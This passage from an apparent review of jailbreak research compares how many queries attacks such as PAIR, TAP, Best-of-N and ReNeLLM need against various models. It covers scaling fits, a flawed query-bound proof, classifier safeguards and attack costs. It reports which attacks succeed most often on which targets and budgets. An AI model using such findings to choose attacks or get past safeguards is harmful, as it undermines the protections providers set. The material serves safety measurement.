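where the last factor makes failures disappear exponentially fast. They explain this by a floor under p: the added string gives even the most resistant request some minimum chance of success. They saw the change on Llama-3.2-3B, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack.

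Biroli attributes the exponential drop to small datasets. In any finite test set, once the attack has succeeded on every other request, only the hardest one still fails, and its failure rate falls exponentially. The mixed set at the start of this section would show the same drop beyond a few thousand attempts, because none of its requests has a p below 0.001. In Biroli's data, the drop began at larger N when the set contained more requests, as this explanation predicts. But Biroli didn't repeat the experiments with adversarial strings, so Halder and colleagues could still be right about a floor in that setting. Attacking a much larger set of requests with the same strings would help show whether there is one.

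*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a different curve, a saturating exponential, to attack success as a function of the attacker's computing resources, across four types of attack.

### Attempts that are not really different

All these forecasts assume that each attempt is a new draw. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that broke this assumption. The team had put each request into a fixed template and sent it 100 times to a target at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Because the prompt never changed and the target added almost no randomness, the 100 replies amounted to one attempt repeated 100 times. The team discovered the problem, which was not visible in any single reply, in July 2026 and reran the whole set of experiments at temperature 1.

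As a check, they recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, taking the median and dividing it by N. After the repair, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low value doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks prompts may return the same refusal to different prompts.

Hughes and colleagues had also found that, at temperature 0, sending an unaltered request 500 times worked barely better than sending it once. At temperature 1, repetition did help, but 500 altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 identical copies.

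Zhang and colleagues also found a case that a Beta distribution fitted badly. Against a defended Llama-3.1-8B, their attack succeeded almost every time on some requests but only rarely on many others. A Beta distribution fitted to 100 attempts gave an ASR@100 of 55%, but the measured figure was 67%. They had modified SABER by changing the fitting method and adding a group of requests with p = 0, so this isn't a direct test of the original. It does show why forecasters should check the fit against the data they already have before extrapolating from it.

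The formulas don't describe attacks that learn from earlier attempts, because their p changes from one attempt to the next. Kazdan et al. and Biroli both exclude PAIR for this reason. PAIR's separate streams are closer to independent attempts than the rounds within a stream are.

### A proposed minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to find a limit that applies to adaptive attacks as well. They ask how much a reply tells the attacker about some unknown property, such as whether an attack will succeed. They measure this as mutual information, I, the average reduction in uncertainty in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Their theorem states that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

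log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. If correct, it would let a provider calculate how many queries it could safely allow.

The experiments testing this relation covered seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models, with at most 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks aimed to jailbreak the model, extract hidden instructions or recover text it had been trained to forget. Depending on the experiment, the attacker saw only the model's answer, or also saw token probabilities, the model's written reasoning, or both.

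For the adaptive attacks, PAIR and GCG, the number of queries was inversely proportional to the estimated information, so doubling the information roughly halved the number of queries. On a log-log plot, where an exact inverse relation has a slope of −1, the seven models had average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only paraphrased the request, without using the replies, showed no such pattern, with slopes from −0.32 to 0.26. Across the experiments, attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen.

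Part of the inverse relation might arise without any learning. If a reply makes clear whether the attack succeeded, I is the uncertainty about success, which shrinks as success becomes rarer. At p = 1%, I is about 0.08 bits and the attacker needs 100 attempts on average; at p = 0.1%, I is about 0.011 bits and the attacker needs 1,000. This can't be the whole explanation, since the paraphrasing attacks didn't follow the pattern.

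A simple case shows that the theorem is wrong. Suppose a hidden property is equally likely to be yes or no, and one reply reveals it exactly. Then I is 1 bit, and one query is enough with no chance of error. But for ε = 0.001, the formula gives a minimum of log₂(1,000), or about ten queries.

The last step of the proof is wrong. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to missing information. It implies that N × I is at least the initial uncertainty about the property minus the uncertainty that an error rate of ε still allows. For a yes-or-no property, this difference is at most 1 bit, but the proof replaces it with log₂(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Applied correctly to the example, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 0.99, which rounds up to one query.

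The formula can hold when the attacker has to identify one of many possibilities, such as the exact wording of a hidden instruction. The version of Fano's inequality that Kaneko and Baldwin give for this case shows that about 2,000 equally likely possibilities are enough to justify the formula at ε = 0.001, but it gives no useful minimum when there are only two.

The log(1/ε) term does belong in a related result about sequential tests, where a tester gathers noisy evidence until one answer is sufficiently certain. That result divides by the average strength of the evidence in each reply, measured by how much more likely the reply is under the true answer than under the false one. The paper's appendix mislabels this quantity as mutual information. When a single reply reveals the answer with certainty, the mutual information is only 1 bit but the strength of the evidence is infinite, so the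 sequential result correctly allows one query.

The theorem's setting also differs from jailbreaking. Its attacker must guess a fixed fact, whereas a jailbreaker must produce a prompt that works, and whether a reply counts as a success varies from prompt to prompt.

The measured correlation doesn't depend on the proof, so it could still help a provider estimate how many fewer queries attacks need when it reveals token probabilities or reasoning. But the provider can't use it to set a safe query limit. At 0.1 bits per reply and ε = 0.001, the published formula gives a minimum of about 100 queries, while the correct calculation for a yes-or-no property gives a minimum of only about ten.

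## How the count differs across attack methods and target models

The original papers on PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N used different budgets, judges and test sets, so their figures can't be used to rank the attacks. *Fair ASR* (He et al., August 2026) reran all three and eight other attacks under the same conditions. Each attack had a budget of 100 queries for each of 200 HarmBench requests. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a later version of the classifier that Chao and colleagues used. The five targets were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o. Every attack that needs an attacker model used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

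| Attack | Type | Average ASR over five targets | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Attacker model | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 8 fixed templates | 90.7% | – |
| CipherChat | 5 fixed templates | 88.5% | – |
| Best-of-N | Random changes | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | Attacker model | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Attacker model | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacker model | 61.7% | 51.2 |
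| PAIR | Attacker model | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | Attacker model | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | Attacker model | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception | 8 fixed templates | 24.1% | – |

The template attacks have no average query count because they run out of prompts after five or eight queries. Two of them still succeeded on more requests than TAP or PAIR did with 100 queries. Best-of-N beat every attack that uses an attacker model except ReNeLLM.

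The ranking depends on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five queries but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100. He and colleagues found the same crossing when they repeated the experiment on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. These are the averages over the five targets:

| Budget | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
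| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

PAIR gained only 18 percentage points from its last 90 queries. He et al. ran it as one conversation of up to 100 rounds instead of the 30 short streams used in its original paper. Starting fresh 30 times might well have succeeded more often, so the 60.8% success rate applies only to the single-conversation version.

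ReNeLLM sends few queries to the target but makes many calls to the attacker model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 60% success on JailbreakBench with a budget of one query, but averaged 17.5 attacker calls per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 queries and averaged 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM discards many drafts before it sends one to the target, and the 17.5 excludes calls to the filter that rejects them. The extra calls may not matter to an attacker who runs a small model at home, since the target's provider sees only the one query.

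The results also depend on the attacker model, though less than on the method. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B raised the HarmBench average from 60.8% to 65.4% for PAIR, from 70.3% to 73.0% for TAP, and from 27.7% to 49.0% for AutoDAN. A few of the average call counts in the appendix can't be right. In one rerun, TAP failed on 29% of requests on GPT-4o. Those failures alone should bring the average to at least 29 calls, but the listed average is 18.1. All the average call counts in the main HarmBench results pass this check.

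*Fair ASR* leaves out multi-turn attacks, which build up to a request over a conversation. On the open model Llama Scout, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports 9.4 trials per goal for the multi-turn attack Crescendo (100% success rate) and 25.4 for TAP (96%). Crescendo may not have this advantage on other targets. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did worse overall than PAIR and TAP on the same query budget.

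### The same attack on different targets

The query count varies at least as much between target models under the same attack as it does between attacks. The table gives ASR@100 and the average number of calls to the target from the main HarmBench experiment.

| Target | TAP | PAIR | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.5%, 10.9 | 74.5%, 32.8 | 93.0%, 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5%, 16.2 | 79.5%, 28.5 | 96.0%, 27.4 |
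| GPT-4o | 85.0%, 27.5 | 78.5%, 29.2 | 54.5%, 64.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.0%, 61.2 | 41.0%, 69.5 | 92.0%, 37.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.5%, 85.7 | 30.5%, 78.8 | 71.0%, 60.9 |

TAP averaged 85.7 queries on gpt-oss-120b, three times as many as on GPT-4o. Most of those queries came from failed searches, which used 100 each. Successful searches averaged about 36 queries, compared with 15 on GPT-4o.

The order of difficulty among the target models was not the same for all three attacks. GPT-4o was much easier to jailbreak than gpt-oss-120b with TAP, but slightly harder with Best-of-N. A developer who tested with only one of these two attacks would therefore reach a different conclusion about which model was safer depending on the attack used.

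He et al. also attacked three newer commercial models, with a budget of 20 queries. They used JailbreakBench again, but with GPT-4o instead of Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and counted only replies with the top score of 5 as successes. The last row shows ReCode, their own attack, which uses an attacker model.

| ASR@20 | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
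| CodeAttack (8 queries) | 86% | 76% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 33% | 36% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 60% | 31% | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 96% | 83% | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 96% | 98% | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The older attacks did far worse on the three commercial models than on the first five targets. The change of judge explains little of this drop. CodeAttack sends the same eight prompts in both experiments, and changing the judge lowered its JailbreakBench success rate on the two gpt-oss models by only 3 and 6 percentage points. Its success rate was 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on the other two commercial models.

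Resistance to known attacks didn't carry over to a new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant of the three models to TAP, which succeeded on 12% of requests, but ReCode succeeded on 80% with the same number of queries (20). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant to ReCode, partly because a content filter blocked 40% of the calls. On that model, a ReCode variant succeeded on 57% of requests and was blocked less often by the filter.

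### Claims of fewer than ten queries

Several papers of 2026 report averages in single figures, but their units differ.

ReCode averaged 7.2 queries per request on GPT-5, 7.5 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.3 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude, however, an appendix lists 1,580 calls for the 100 requests, or 15.8 per request. The averages cover every request and count a failure as 20 queries, so they are more complete than the other low figures.

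*Break Me If You Can* reports 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its own attack. This counts calls to the target and to a small model that repairs badly formatted output, but not calls to the judges. The paper's figure of 35.3 for PAIR corresponds to about 18 queries to the target, a little over twice the new attack's count.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports still lower averages of 1.48 queries on one dataset and 1.37 on JailbreakBench, across six target models. Its attack targets models that can call external functions, and each call to the target model counts as one query. With averages this low, more than half of the searches must have ended at the first query. Averages should be read alongside success rates, because an attack can use few queries and still rarely succeed. In the same paper's tests on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, Crescendo averaged about seven queries and succeeded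 on 2% of requests.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports averages from about 1.1 attempts on DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 2.6 on GPT-5.2, with a limit of five. An attempt is a single use of any of 30 published attacks, however many queries that attack sends. The researchers had already tried every attack on 50 other requests and put the most successful first. The averages exclude those 1,500 trials. When the researchers used a random order instead, success within five attempts on GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 19%. The low averages therefore apply to an attacker who already knows which attacks work on the model.

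### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues studied how much an attack's outcome depends on the relative ability of the attacker model and the target. They tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets, on 50 HarmBench requests. The attackers were open models whose safety training the team had removed so that they would not refuse to take part. For each pair, the team ran up to four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, with at most 25 attempts per request, and used only the most successful attack in the analysis.

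They measured ability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, their median trend is

logit(ASR@25) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The result is an S-shaped curve:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted ASR@25 |
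|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 50% | 70% | 9% |

A lower ASR@25 implies that an attack needs more queries to reach a given success rate, but Panfilov and colleagues didn't measure how many more. The trend suggests that He and colleagues' results on GPT-5 understate what TAP could do, since their attacker model had only 7 billion parameters.

Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the forecast. The researchers suspect the cause was the models' safety training, which made the Llama 2 models refuse even some harmless requests.

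Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), attributes robustness mostly to such investment. In a competition where people attacked a range of models, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues had found an R² of 0.83 across targets, excluding the four Llama models. Two differences between the studies may explain some of the gap. Panfilov's models ranged from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, which makes a trend easier to see. Their attackers were also language models following four fixed procedures, while human competitors can invent new ones.

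### Added safeguards

A developer can also add a separate classifier to block harmful prompts or replies. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* measured the effect of adding Llama Guard to GPT-5.2. With the attacks in their original order, the success rate fell from 36% to 3% on the first attempt and from 77% to 19% within five attempts. The average number of attempts rose from 2.6 to 4.55, out of a maximum of five.

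The classifier protected the model partly by making the attacker's ranking of attacks less accurate. The attack that had worked best without the classifier dropped out of the top ten, and the one in seventh place became the best. A scheduler that used a language model to match attacks to requests, and updated its order after each request, brought the success rate within five attempts back up to 35%, compared with 80% for the same scheduler without the classifier.

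AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its expert testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, that time rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, puts the increase at about 40-fold. These figures are for human working time and come without query counts. The 10-minute time was unusually short because, as Davies explains, the testers used a public attack they already knew.

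The extra protection was narrow, since on one model the testers needed about 5 hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

AISI's automated attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 against GPT-5's input classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of testing on a later version of Anthropic's system, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model.

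### The newest models

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

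A model that resists universal jailbreaks can still be jailbroken on individual requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco ran TAP on 7,826 requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. TAP succeeded on 5.0% of requests on Fable 5, 8.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.8% on the newer Fable 5.1. The search ran for three layers, revised each prompt three times and kept up to four prompts per layer. Under TAP's published design, these settings allow at most 24 queries per request.

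Longer searches might not have gained much. On both Fable models, slightly more than half of the recorded successes came in the first layer. The count by layer includes 477 successes on Fable 5, but the judges confirmed only 393, so some were probably false. On Fable 5.1, an attack that rephrases the request persuasively without using feedback from the target succeeded 7.6% of the time, almost as often as TAP. On Fable 5 it succeeded only 0.4% of the time, so searching helped far more there. Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference.

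PAIR was allowed up to 96 queries per request on Opus 4.8, about as many as Chao and colleagues allowed in 2024, and succeeded on 7.7% of requests. The model that scored replies during the search flagged successes on nearly half of all requests, but the five judges rejected most of them. Each search stopped at the first flagged reply, so many probably ended on a false success with most of their queries unused. The 7.7% therefore probably understates PAIR's success rate with 96 queries.

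*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks at a limit of ten queries, using 100 AdvBench requests and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. On Claude Haiku 5.5, PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests, TAP on 15% and the paper's own attack on 19%. On GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, the same three attacks succeeded on 39%, 67% and 78%, respectively.

For the newest targets, these studies report success either at one small budget, by layer of search, or by cost. None gives the success rate at every budget up to 100, as He and colleagues did for GPT-4o. GPT-6 appears only as one of the five judges in Franco's study.
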